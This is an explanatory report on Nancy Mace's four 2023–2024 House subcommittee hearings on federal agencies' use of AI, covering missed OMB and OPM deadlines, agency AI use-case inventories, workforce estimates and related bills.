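# Nancy Mace's House hearings on how federal agencies use artificial intelligence, 2023–2024

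## The subcommittee, its four hearings and the rules it was checking

Between September 2023 and March 2024, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held four hearings on artificial intelligence and the federal government. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired them. They covered how agencies were using AI, the supply of people able to work on it and, twice, the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The hearings were a form of congressional oversight, in which members publicly question people about how the executive branch carries out the law. Members may then legislate, write letters or take no further action.

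Mace's panel, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, was new. James Comer of Kentucky, who chaired its parent House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, announced on 31 January 2023 that an older Government Operations subcommittee would split in two, MeriTalk reported. Gerry Connolly of Virginia became the new panel's ranking member, its senior Democrat. Four years earlier, he had folded a separate technology subcommittee into Government Operations because both topics interested him, according to Federal News Network.

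Under the committee's rules, as printed in the Congressional Record (2023), Mace's subcommittee was responsible for information security and privacy, the management of information technology across the government, and procurement. Another subcommittee was responsible for the federal civil service, including pay and job classification. How agencies buy and run AI systems therefore clearly fell within Mace's remit. Whether the government has a proper job category for AI specialists was, on paper, mainly a matter for the other subcommittee, although Comer could refer extra matters to any subcommittee.

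The subcommittee's first hearing, on 8 March 2023, covered AI in general. The witnesses were Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, an MIT professor, an IBM executive and a researcher from an AI policy center. Mace read an opening statement and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. She and Connolly started on good terms. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), Connolly thanks Mace for consulting him on the agenda, and Mace calls cybersecurity one of the few areas where Congress had managed to be "bipartisan and not crazy". They later sponsored a bill together to expand AI training for federal employees. Over two years the subcommittee held 19 hearings, on subjects including ransomware and Chinese-made cameras. Two were on deepfakes, a subject on which Mace also introduced legislation.

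### How such a hearing works

The party in control picks most of the witnesses. At least three days before a hearing, members receive a memo naming the witnesses and explaining why they are coming. The ranking member supplies the same details for anyone the minority has asked for. The Democrats got one witness per panel, so across the three hearings with outside experts, the majority's witnesses outnumbered theirs nine to three. A count of how many witnesses favored or attacked a policy therefore mostly reflects who invited them. Testimony against the inviting side's position is stronger evidence. In March 2024, Connolly defended Biden's order by quoting what "Majority-picked witnesses" had said about it in December.

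Witnesses submit written statements, a day in advance where possible. They swear an oath if the chair asks for one, as Mace did at all four hearings, and then speak for five minutes. Members then question them for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. The rules also allow a longer format of up to 30 minutes a side, with committee staff asking the questions if the chair or the members want it. Afterwards members can send written "questions for the record". The printed transcripts list them for the September and December hearings but not for January or March.

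A subcommittee has little power to compel action. Mace could call hearings (with Comer's approval of the date), take testimony, and draft bills to send to the full committee. She could not issue subpoenas, because the rules reserve that power to the full committee's chair, who also orders depositions. Comer used subpoenas freely. The House Oversight Committee counts more than 50 in its report on those two years, *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025), including one that brought the director of the Secret Service to testify in July 2024. But a subpoena can only compel testimony or documents, so it could not make an office publish guidance that was two years late.

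Without a subpoena, agencies have a lot of say over whom they send to testify. In July 2023 the subcommittee asked for a Senate-confirmed under secretary of defense to explain a failed travel-booking system. The Defense Department instead sent a career employee who could not answer the members' questions. Seven weeks later Mace thanked Biden's science adviser for coming in person and complained that agencies sometimes send "the assistant to the assistant to the assistant".

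### The four hearings

| Date | Title | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence? | Agencies' own uses of AI and the safeguards on them | Arati Prabhakar (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy); Craig Martell (Defense Department); Eric Hysen (Department of Homeland Security) |
| 6 December 2023 | White House Policy on AI | Biden's executive order and the draft rules for agencies | Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation); Daniel Ho (Stanford); Kate Goodloe (BSA, The Software Alliance); Ross Nodurft (Alliance for Digital Innovation); Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), minority witness |
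| 17 January 2024 | Toward an AI-Ready Workforce | Training people for AI-related work, in and out of government | William Scherlis (Carnegie Mellon); Timi Hadra (IBM); Costis Toregas (George Washington University), minority witness |
| 21 March 2024 | White House Overreach on AI | Whether the executive order exceeds the president's powers | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute); Jennifer Huddleston (Cato Institute); Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute); Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), minority witness |

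Richard Levin, a former president of Yale and an adviser to the online-course company Coursera, fell ill and missed the January hearing, so Mace entered his testimony into the record.

Only the September hearing had serving officials as witnesses. Prabhakar ran the White House science office and advised the president on AI. Martell was the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Hysen was chief information officer at Homeland Security, which had named him its first chief AI officer that day. The witnesses at the later hearings all came from universities, think tanks, trade associations or, in Hadra's case, a technology company. Outside witnesses can judge a policy, sometimes better than the officials who wrote it, but they cannot explain why an agency missed a deadline.

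### The two offices that did not testify

That gap matters because Mace's sharpest complaints concerned two offices that appeared at none of the four hearings. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets federal hiring and job-classification rules. The committee's list of witnesses at all 19 subcommittee hearings includes nobody from either office.

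The committee's report does not establish whether Mace invited OMB or OPM officials. Its list of witnesses has the word "Invited" after the name of John Podesta, a White House climate adviser, for a different subcommittee's hearing in December 2024. That usually means the witness did not come. No OMB or OPM official is listed this way under Mace's hearings, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the under secretary whom the Defense Department declined to send in July 2023. Mace's four opening statements are somewhat stronger evidence, because she complained readily about no-shows but did not accuse either office of refusing to come. It is more likely that the subcommittee never formally asked, but it may have received a refusal that was not recorded.

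Officials from both offices did testify before the full committee, on which Mace also sat. OPM's director, Kiran Ahuja, appeared on 9 March 2023, the day after the subcommittee's general hearing on AI. OMB's deputy director for management, Jason Miller, followed on 30 April 2024, and OPM's acting director, Rob Shriver, on 22 May 2024. All three sessions fell outside the period of Mace's four hearings, and the committee's own summary of them focuses on telework.

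Prabhakar could partly stand in for an OMB witness, because Congress had told OMB to write its guidance in coordination with the science office. But the five-minute rule limited Mace's questioning, and members were due on the floor for votes. She spent much of her time asking how often Prabhakar had briefed Biden and how well the president understood AI, and reached the overdue guidance in the last 25 seconds. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Prabhakar replied that OMB was working on it "in a very focused manner" and added, "We will get there." She gave no reason for the delay and no date. No witness could stand in for OPM, because the January panel on the workforce consisted of two academics and an IBM executive.

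### The rules, in order of date

The subcommittee judged the executive branch against five documents, which differ considerably in legal force. One is a statute with deadlines. Two are presidential orders, which bind agencies until a president withdraws them. The other two, a voluntary framework and a draft, were not binding at the time.

**Executive Order 13960 (3 December 2020).** Donald Trump signed this order in the last weeks of his first term. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) created the use-case inventories, which are public lists of how each agency uses or plans to use AI. It gave a council of the agencies' chief information officers 60 days to settle the format. Each agency then had 180 days to compile its first inventory and had to prepare a new one every year, leaving out classified and sensitive uses. By September 2023 agencies had posted hundreds of entries, but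 there were omissions, which Mace raised in her opening statement.

**The AI in Government Act (27 December 2020).** Congress passed this law three weeks later, and it set the deadlines Mace kept returning to. It gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on buying and using AI. Counting from enactment, that deadline was 23 September 2021. The 270-day figure appears in the House-passed bill in the Congressional Record (2020), and press reports round it to nine months. OPM had 18 months to identify the skills that AI jobs require, create or update a job category for them, and work out how many such employees the government had and would need. Those months also ran from enactment, according to the U.S. Code note *Update of Occupational Series for Artificial Intelligence*, so OPM's deadline was 27 June 2022. Both deadlines fell under Biden, who took office in January 2021.

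On 14 September 2023 Mace slightly overstated OMB's delay when she called it "more than 2 years behind schedule". It was nine days short of two years. She correctly said OPM was more than a year overdue, as it was then 14 and a half months late. In February 2024 Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor from the December panel, likewise told Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) that OPM's requirements had been due more than a year and a half earlier.

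OMB's delay also held up the other agencies. The U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) gave each agency 180 days from the date of OMB's memorandum to publish either a plan for following it or a written statement that the agency did not use AI and did not expect to. Had OMB been on time, the agencies' plans would have been due by 22 March 2022, but without a memorandum the 180 days never began. The act also required OMB to update the memorandum every two years for a decade. On the original schedule, the first update was due by 23 September 2023, the week after Mace's first hearing on the subject, but OMB had not yet published the memorandum itself.

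In early 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency within the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a method for finding and managing the risks of an AI system. Congress had directed NIST to write it, and NIST consulted openly with companies and researchers. The framework is voluntary, so it gave agencies no deliverables or deadlines. It came up at the hearings because members wanted to know whether the government was following its own advice. Prabhakar told Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, that agencies were starting to use the approach. She called it "table stakes", a minimum that showed an organization was at least asking the right questions.

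**Executive Order 14110 (30 October 2023).** Biden's order went much further than Trump's. It gave agencies roughly 150 tasks to carry out over the following year and beyond, by Mace's count in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024). It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply for national defense, to require companies developing powerful new AI systems to notify the government and share their safety test results. Connolly praised the order. Mace welcomed parts of it in December, but by March she was calling its use of the Defense Production Act illegal. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

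**The draft OMB memo (1 November 2023).** Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, OMB published proposed rules for how agencies may use the technology. They set minimum safeguards for rights-impacting AI, which can affect people's civil rights or access to services, and for safety-impacting AI. The draft did not yet bind agencies. The public had until 5 December to comment, and the subcommittee met on 6 December. Mace doubted that agencies would keep to the new timetable, and pointed out that Congress had ordered this guidance in 2020. It was due by 23 September 2021, so even the draft was more than 25 months late.

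## What agencies disclosed about their AI, and the guidance that came late

When Mace opened her hearing on 14 September 2023, many agencies had posted an incomplete list of their AI uses or none at all, and OMB had still not told them how to buy and use the technology. Most of her evidence came from one Stanford study. The three officials who testified said little in response to it, mainly because members spent most of their time on other subjects.

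### How an agency makes an inventory

An inventory is a table with one row per use of AI. The Commerce Department listed software that counts seabirds in drone photographs, and OPM listed a tool that matches job seekers to openings on the government's hiring site. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives the minimum contents of a row in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023): details that identify the use, a contact, a summary, the stage of development, and whether the agency can release the entry to the public. The council of chief information officers set this format in guidance dated October 2021, about eight months late.

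Agencies leave classified uses and most research off the list. Trump's order exempted independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the government-wide totals exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An agency may also list a use but withhold part of the entry. The Justice Department did this for some sensitive law enforcement uses, applying the standard it uses for freedom-of-information requests, according to DOJ's *AI Inventory* (2025).

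Each agency sends its inventory to OMB and posts the releasable part on its own website. OMB then merges the public files into one, as OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* explains. Since the 2024 round, OMB has posted the combined file on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Mace and Langworthy both traced the inventories to Trump's order. By the time they spoke, Congress had also required them by law, in the Advancing American AI Act, which passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. Agencies now cite both, as EPA does in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). Mace could have pressed harder, because a covered agency that used AI but kept no inventory in September 2023 was disregarding the act as well as Trump's order.

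### What Mace alleged, and how well it holds up

In her opening statement, Mace said that many agencies had posted no inventory and that others had left out important uses. Her only example was Homeland Security. The House Oversight Committee's transcript has "DHS submitting an important facial recognition program", but she clearly meant "omitting", the word in her prepared remarks in the committee's *Mace* (2023). The two words sound alike, so either Mace or the transcriber could have made the mistake. Neither version names the program.

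She took all this from a white paper that Stanford's AI institute had issued in December 2022. The institute's researchers, including Mace's later witness Daniel Ho, looked for public evidence that anyone had carried out the legal requirements for federal AI. Lawrence's *Bureaucratic Challenge AI*, a later conference version of the study, counts 45 requirements and reports that the team could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of them. The team also checked transparency requirements at up to 220 agencies. Nearly half had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

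Because the researchers looked for published evidence, they would have counted a failure if an agency had compiled an inventory and sent it to OMB but never posted it. That is fair for inventories, which were supposed to be public. But agencies could meet some other requirements out of public view, so the 40 percent figure may understate how much the government had done.

GAO's review, published on 12 December 2023, is a useful check because it drew on the files that agencies had sent to OMB. It covered 23 large civilian agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty had submitted inventories, which listed 1,241 uses of AI in total. The agencies had marked 888 of these as fit for release, and for the other 353 they had either said no or left the question blank. Since most of the large agencies had submitted inventories, those missing in the Stanford count were probably mostly from smaller ones.

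Most of the lists were incomplete, and some included entries that did not belong. Only five of the 20 agencies supplied all the required information for every use: Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, OPM and Social Security. Together those five listed 19 uses, about 1.5 percent of the government's entries, and none of them listed more than six. Nine agencies included 277 research projects that the rules exclude, and the State Department later withdrew 15 entries because they were not AI. Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development. Its officials told GAO that none of the template's options fitted and that the template had no box for "other".

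So the audit supports Mace's word "incomplete", but mostly in the sense of blank or wrong fields. GAO compared the entries with the template and did not look for systems that agencies had left off, so its review neither confirms nor refutes the charge about facial recognition. The review does cite GAO's June 2021 finding that 20 agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems, and that most of them did not track the externally owned systems that their staff used. That finding suggests how such gaps arise, since an agency can hardly list software that it does not know its staff are using.

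In his opening statement, Connolly named the Department of Housing and Urban Development among the agencies using AI chatbots to communicate with the public. The department had reported no AI uses in 2022. This may have been another omission, though nobody remarked on it. The department may have introduced the chatbot later, or may not have thought of it as AI.

### The testimony

The hearing ran from 1:02 to 2:41 p.m., with a recess for votes. Prabhakar spoke first and said that the White House was writing an executive order while OMB worked on guidance for agencies. Mace cut her short because the votes were about to start. They came just as the last witness finished, and Mace decided to ask her own questions before the recess.

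Mace's first ten interventions were all about Biden. Prabhakar said she had briefed him "multiple times", declined to repeat what he had said in private, and called his understanding of AI "excellent". Mace then asked what Prabhakar's office did before turning to the inventories, which she said the press had rightly criticized as inconsistent and incomplete. Prabhakar did not dispute the criticism. She called the inventory "very much work in progress" and said her office was working with agencies. Mace then turned to the overdue guidance.

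Mace left Prabhakar only ten seconds to explain the two-year delay, and nobody returned to the guidance after the break. The majority's summary, the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Poses Promise Peril*, quotes the exchange up to Mace's "Two years late?" but omits Prabhakar's closing assurance. OMB published its draft guidance 48 days after the hearing.

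Chuck Edwards, a North Carolina Republican, chaired the rest of the session, and Mace asked no more questions. Edwards gave his own five minutes to Langworthy, who used part of the time to ask Prabhakar to pledge to work for consistent, complete and accurate inventories. She agreed that the lists mattered and said that progress would continue, without explicitly making the pledge.

Craig Martell of the Defense Department defined modern AI as "statistics at scale", in which people gather a great deal of data about the past, build a model from it, and use the model to predict. He compared it to linear regression, which fits a line to data points. A statistical model will sometimes be wrong, so whoever deploys it has to know when that happens and what to do about it. He gave the example of a system that labels a school bus as a truck, with a human alongside to catch the mistake. Martell also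 objected to talking about AI as one thing that a country either has or lacks. A model can do well at one task and badly at another, so he wanted people to weigh the benefits and dangers of each use separately.

William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked where a human fits in when the point of an AI-enabled drone swarm is its speed. Martell answered that troops would train with such a system until they knew the conditions under which it fails, and that whoever decided to deploy it would be responsible. That is a weaker safeguard than the one in the school bus example, because the human judgment comes before the system acts and nobody is there to correct individual errors.

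Martell's argument for judging each use of AI separately is also a good argument for inventories, since outsiders need a list of uses to judge them. But his own department does not appear in the public totals. GAO had reported in March 2022 that the Pentagon lacked a high-level plan for fixing the weaknesses in its internal AI inventory. The department had still not fully carried out GAO's recommendations by November 2023, and no member asked Martell about this.

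Eric Hysen described three uses at Homeland Security. At the San Ysidro border crossing in San Diego, a model flagged a suspicious pattern in a car's crossing history. Hysen said the officer would probably have had no other reason to inspect the car further. A second inspection found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 of methamphetamine in the rear panels and gas tank. In Operation Renewed Hope, a campaign against online child sexual abuse that had ended the month before, algorithms enhanced old images and gave agents new leads. The operation identified 311 previously unknown victims. At some airports, travelers who opted in could check a bag, pass through security and board using a photograph, without taking out a wallet.

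The department chose these examples itself, and they are hard to generalize from. Hysen did not say how many cars the model wrongly flags, or how many of the 311 victims agents found through the enhanced images, and nobody asked him. Mace's most specific accusation was that a facial recognition program was missing from the department's inventory, but neither she nor anyone else asked Hysen about it. As the department's chief information officer, he was the one witness who could have answered. He had just described face matching at airports, and he also mentioned new limits on facial recognition that the department had issued that week.

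Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican with a background in law enforcement, was not on the subcommittee but had asked to take part. He said he was "strongly against" the government using AI to enforce laws and regulations. He also worried that it would dull officers' instincts, the way GPS had left most people unable to read a map. Hysen replied that AI supports officers' decisions but officers remain responsible for them. He added that it was repetitive paperwork that dulled their focus, and that AI could do that work for them. Higgins said this was the answer he had hoped for.

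It does not fully answer Higgins's objection. At San Ysidro the officer made the decision, but only about a car the model had flagged. If officers learn to wait for a flag, they may look less closely at cars without one, which is much the same loss of instinct he had in mind.

### The inventories since 2023

OMB published the newest combined inventory, for 2025, on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It has 3,611 entries, about half of them in use or on trial. It was late, though for a different reason than OMB's guidance. A 43-day government shutdown pushed the deadline for agencies to post their lists from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026.

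Press reports differ on how fast the total grew in 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105 percent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70 percent. Both figures are correct, but they start from different counts for 2024. GovExec's starts from 1,757 uses, and FedScoop's from a later count of 2,133, which appears in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The later count is the better base. For 2023, the best guide is Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which puts the 2025 total at five times the 2023 total.

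| Inventory | Uses reported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241 | 20 large civilian agencies, including 353 uses not cleared for the public (GAO) |
| 2023 | roughly 700 | 21 agencies (calculated from Brookings) |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 41 agencies; an earlier count gave 1,757 (ExecutiveGov, GovExec) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 agencies submitted, 41 of them with uses to list (GovExec, Brookings) |

Some of the 15 agencies that submitted but listed no uses probably had only ordinary office software to declare, which agencies now report on a separate form. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only this kind of software, such as Microsoft's Copilot.

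The table is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, because the reporting changed along with the technology. NASA listed 390 uses in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the latest jump came from new reporting requirements, which brought in research projects, and not from any major change in what the agency does. NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase that year. The Justice Department went from four entries in 2022, all properly filled in, to more than 300 in 2025. I find it hard to believe

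 that adoption alone explains a rise that steep. Some of the growth is real all the same. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed the same 11 agencies from one year to the next and found that their reported uses went from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, was asked whether better reporting or new uses lay behind the 2025 rise. "It's probably both and also NASA," she told FedScoop.

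Old faults persist in the inventories. Homeland Security sent auditors its 2023 inventory to show that it had fixed the problems, but gaps remained, according to the status notes to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the 2025 inventory, some agencies still give their entries no permanent ID, so outsiders cannot reliably follow a system from year to year. Brookings also notes that the lists omit any AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team.

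The most serious gap is in what agencies disclose about risk. They must label "high-impact" uses and describe the testing, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025, according to Brookings. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs published more about its precautions in 2024 than in 2025.

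The high-impact label depends on a distinction close to the one Hysen drew for Higgins, between AI that informs a decision and AI that makes it. A use is now high-impact only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas under Biden AI only had to significantly influence the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those with Biden's risk labels kept an equivalent one under Trump, while 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis. Friedler thinks the principal-basis test is very hard to apply, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. The San Ysidro model would plainly count under her test, but an agency could argue that it doesn't under the current one.

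The Small Business Administration, one of the smaller agencies, reported no AI uses in 2022. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that by September 2026 the agency's inspector general was telling it to set up an AI governance board, write a strategy for generative AI and classify its high-impact uses better.

### The bills

Mace told the September hearing that she was developing legislation to make agencies use AI "effectively, safely, and transparently". Six months later she co-sponsored a bill that Comer introduced, with Connolly, Langworthy, Higgins and Khanna among the other sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024) would have required each agency to keep a public AI plan, including the inventory already required by law, at a predictable web address. Agencies would also have had to notify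 people when AI had "substantively and meaningfully informed" a decision about them, a much broader test than "principal basis", and offer an appeal that did not rely on the AI.

The full committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 3 on 7 March 2024, two days after Comer introduced it, but did not send it to the House until 18 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). The House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No successor seems to have passed. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images posted without consent.

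Mace's bill with Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, did not get as far. Khanna, the only Democrat to question the witnesses in September, said that their SEARCH Act would basically require agencies to use AI to improve search on their websites. The official title, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4793* (2023), refers only to "the latest available technology". Prabhakar called search a great example of what language-based AI could do for the public, but warned that simply relying on a chatbot would solve few problems. Khanna had introduced the bill on 20 July 2023, and the House referred it to the Oversight Committee the same day. CongressDocket's *Streamlining Effective Access and Retrieval of Content to Help Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after that.

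## Whether the government has people who can use AI

Besides rules for using AI, agencies need staff who can judge an AI system. OPM's overdue tasks under the AI in Government Act were to list the skills involved, create or update a job series (the official category the government uses to classify and fill a post), count each agency's AI employees, and forecast how many each would need in two and five years. Mace told the subcommittee on 17 January 2024 that Congress had asked OPM to identify gaps in AI talent and create an AI job series, and that OPM had "done neither of these things", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Toward an AI-Ready Workforce* (2024).

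She was right about the job series, but she left out the one task OPM had finished, a list of AI skills published in July 2023, just over a year late, as MeriTalk noted in its report on the hearing. Her claim about the count is harder to judge. GAO had reported in December that OPM had given it no documentation of an estimate or a forecast, but in February OPM told Nextgov/FCW that it had completed both. Mace's charge therefore matched the public record when she made it, though the work may already have been under way. The act also gave OPM some discretion, because it required the estimate only "to the extent appropriate".

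OPM told GAO that a single job series for AI would not suit agencies' different needs, since people in many occupations do AI work. In April 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) instead set criteria for AI positions. A post counts as one if the work fits OPM's definition of AI, is regular, takes up at least 25 percent of the employee's time, and needs higher-level AI skills that the agency would require when hiring. Agencies may add "AI" in parentheses to an existing job title, but only where AI work takes up most of the employee's time. A statistician who spends a third of the week building machine-learning models could therefore hold an AI position without the label, and would be left out of a count based on job titles.

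Hinton also repeated that OPM had finished the count and forecast, but gave no numbers. OPM had first said this two months before it published the 25 percent test, so it is unclear which definition the count used. OPM's *Appendix* to its fiscal 2026 budget reporting says the agency has completed the corrective actions and is reporting them to GAO. The appendix covers only recommendations still listed as open, or as closed but not implemented, so the matter was formally unresolved more than three years after the deadline.

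### The estimates of savings and jobs

Mace cited two estimates in her opening statement in September 2023, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. The consulting firm Deloitte calculated that automating federal employees' tasks could eventually save "as much as $41 billion" a year. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, and a research center at IBM identified 130,000 federal positions that AI would probably affect. About 20,000 of them were for tax examiners and agents at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

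Deloitte's number is an upper limit with no date attached, and it puts a price on hours of work. Those hours become savings only if agencies then employ fewer people or avoid hiring more. The other study counted jobs that AI would affect, which could mean anything from filling in forms faster to being laid off. Neither number is a forecast of job losses. Deloitte and IBM both sell technology services to the government, so they have an interest in large estimates.

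Mace nevertheless asked whether the IRS needed to recruit tens of thousands of people if AI might change, or take over, many of its existing employees' jobs. Her figures don't show that the IRS could do without the new hires. If AI halved the time an audit took, the IRS could cut examiners or do more audits, and that choice is a decision about tax enforcement. Mace had said earlier in the same statement that AI would free federal employees for "higher order work".

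That is close to Connolly's position. In January he said that AI should be a tool "to enhance the job, not replace the worker". That goal leaves open how many workers an agency needs once each can do more. In support of it, Timi Hadra, the IBM executive on the January panel, said that after IBM automated some of its human resources work, most people in that department moved up a job band. She did not say how many people the department had before and after.

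In her January statement, Mace also cited a global survey in which employers expected AI to lead to "a 25 percent net increase in jobs". A rise that large would be extraordinary. The survey more likely found that the share of employers expecting AI to add jobs was 25 percentage points higher than the share expecting it to cut them, which does not measure how many jobs would be added or cut.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told the December hearing that under 1 percent of people with AI PhDs go into public service. The figure shows how rarely the government attracts top researchers, but most of the AI work that the January witnesses described does not need a doctorate. The figure also leaves out contractors, and IBM alone had more than 4,300 people working alongside federal staff.

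Pay is an obvious part of the explanation, but no member asked about federal salaries in January. The Partnership for Public Service (2024) wrote in a letter for the record that the government's pay system dates from 1949 and was designed for clerical workers. It asked Congress to tie pay to the market for each occupation.

### What the January witnesses said

William Scherlis, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worried mainly that enthusiasm for AI would lead people to overlook its weaknesses. A model trained entirely on correct examples can still give wrong answers, he said, because it works statistically and lumps similar things together. Undergraduates learn to fool face recognition systems, and researchers know how to get around the safeguards on chatbots. He compared the problem to cybersecurity, where a buyer can measure what a system does and what it costs but cannot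 easily measure how secure it is. His remedies included better engineering and new kinds of AI, but he most emphasized making staff at every level aware of the pitfalls.

Mace asked Hadra how Congress could prepare federal workers for AI without knowing what skills they already had. Hadra recommended SkillsBuild, IBM's free online courses. Mace then asked whether IBM had counted its own AI-qualified employees. Hadra didn't have the number, but said IBM had required all its staff to take about 12 hours of AI training in 2023. Mace treated this as proof that IBM at least tracked a metric. Course completion is much easier to track than what Congress wanted from OPM, since a short course does not make someone an AI specialist.

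Costis Toregas of George Washington University, the Democrats' witness, came closest to explaining why it is hard to count people with AI skills. Employers and colleges had no standard terms for those skills, he said, so employers ask for a bachelor's degree instead. The cybersecurity field had taken at least eight years to develop standard terms, and several agencies still promoted their own versions.

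Toregas wanted the country to adapt what it had built for cybersecurity instead of starting again. In his written testimony, he pointed to apprenticeships, scholarships that students repay with government service, and a network that helps several hundred colleges share courses and train teachers (Toregas, 2024). He also proposed a national system for tracking AI students and teachers by region and estimating how many AI workers government and industry would need. It would be modeled on CyberSeek, a public-private partnership that does something similar for cybersecurity.

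Mace said in her opening statement that the country was still short 700,000 cybersecurity workers, which casts some doubt on this plan because the shortage remained after more than a decade of the investment Toregas praised. She thought it would have been much worse without short courses and certificates. That may be true, but neither she nor Toregas had evidence of how much difference the programs had made. Toregas's proposal to count people first would at least make it possible to tell whether an AI version of the programs was working.

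Much of the 77-minute hearing had little to do with federal employees, and Mace was the only person who mentioned OPM aloud. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how to find enough teachers. He had founded a charter school that might get 90 applicants for an English post and 11 for one in math or science. Khanna asked about community colleges and regional inequality, and Langworthy asked about IBM's retraining and high school graduates in his rural district. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked about private employers' résumé-screening software, which can reject people without degrees.

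### Degree requirements in federal contracts

Hadra's most specific complaint was that federal contracts shut out capable people who have no degree. These contracts often set minimum qualifications for each type of worker. For an entry-level cybersecurity analyst, she said, one contract might require a bachelor's degree plus one year of experience, while another might accept four years of experience in place of the degree.

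IBM trains cybersecurity apprentices in six months. An apprentice who finishes with no degree or earlier experience fails both parts of the first test and is three and a half years short on the second. IBM cannot put that person on the contract, even if it thinks they are ready. Mace suggested that such apprentices might be better qualified than some graduates. Hadra had no data comparing the two, and IBM would benefit from having more people it could bill for. But her example does show that the rule measures time served and ignores what a person can do.

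Dropping the degree requirement would solve only part of the problem. Under the first contract, the apprentice would still need a year of experience. An agency could also keep the second contract's four years as a separate requirement.

Mace and Krishnamoorthi sponsored a bill to remove degree requirements from federal contracting jobs, Federal News Network reported, and later the Skills-Based Federal Contracting Act. FedScoop's *Senate advances bill to eliminate education requirements in federal contracting jobs* (2026) connects Mace's campaign to the IBM testimony. The act would bar minimum education requirements unless the contracting officer explains in writing why the agency needs them, and it would give OMB 180 days to issue guidance.

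The bill's effect on Hadra's apprentices depends on how it treats experience. The House Oversight Committee said it covers "education or experience" requirements. But the official title in the Congressional Record's *Skills-Based Federal Contracting Act of 2025* mentions only education, and Bureaucracy Times' *Bill Busters* (2026) reports that the bill would repeal a 2001 limit on experience requirements for IT work without replacing it. If that is right, agencies could more easily demand years of experience, and a six-month apprentice could be no better off.

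The House passed the bill in February 2026. The Senate had passed it by 1 October, according to FedScoop's *Bill to scrap education requirements in federal contracting jobs heads to Trump’s desk* (2026). On 3 December, Newsroom America's *Three House Bills Presented to the President* (2026) reported that the bill had reached Trump but did not say whether he would sign it.

### The AI Training Expansion Act

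In July 2023, Mace and Connolly introduced H.R. 4503, the *AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), to address the skills gap. A 2022 law already required OMB to provide AI training for employees who buy goods and services. The bill would have extended that training to managers, supervisors, and staff in data and technology jobs. They would have learned what AI is and how it works, the role of data, AI's benefits and risks, how to reduce those risks, and what an agency should consider before deploying AI.

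Scherlis called the bill vital, and its contents match his concern about awareness. But Connolly told the hearing that training should go beyond "an AI awareness exercise" and reach employees "up and down the organizational chart". The bill fell short of both aims, because its topics were introductory and it would not have covered, for example, a benefits clerk who used an AI tool every day but managed nobody. OMB would have had to revise the course in response to feedback, but feedback is a more reliable measure of whether people liked a course than of whether they learned anything. In its letter, the Partnership for Public Service suggested that Congress first evaluate the existing program.

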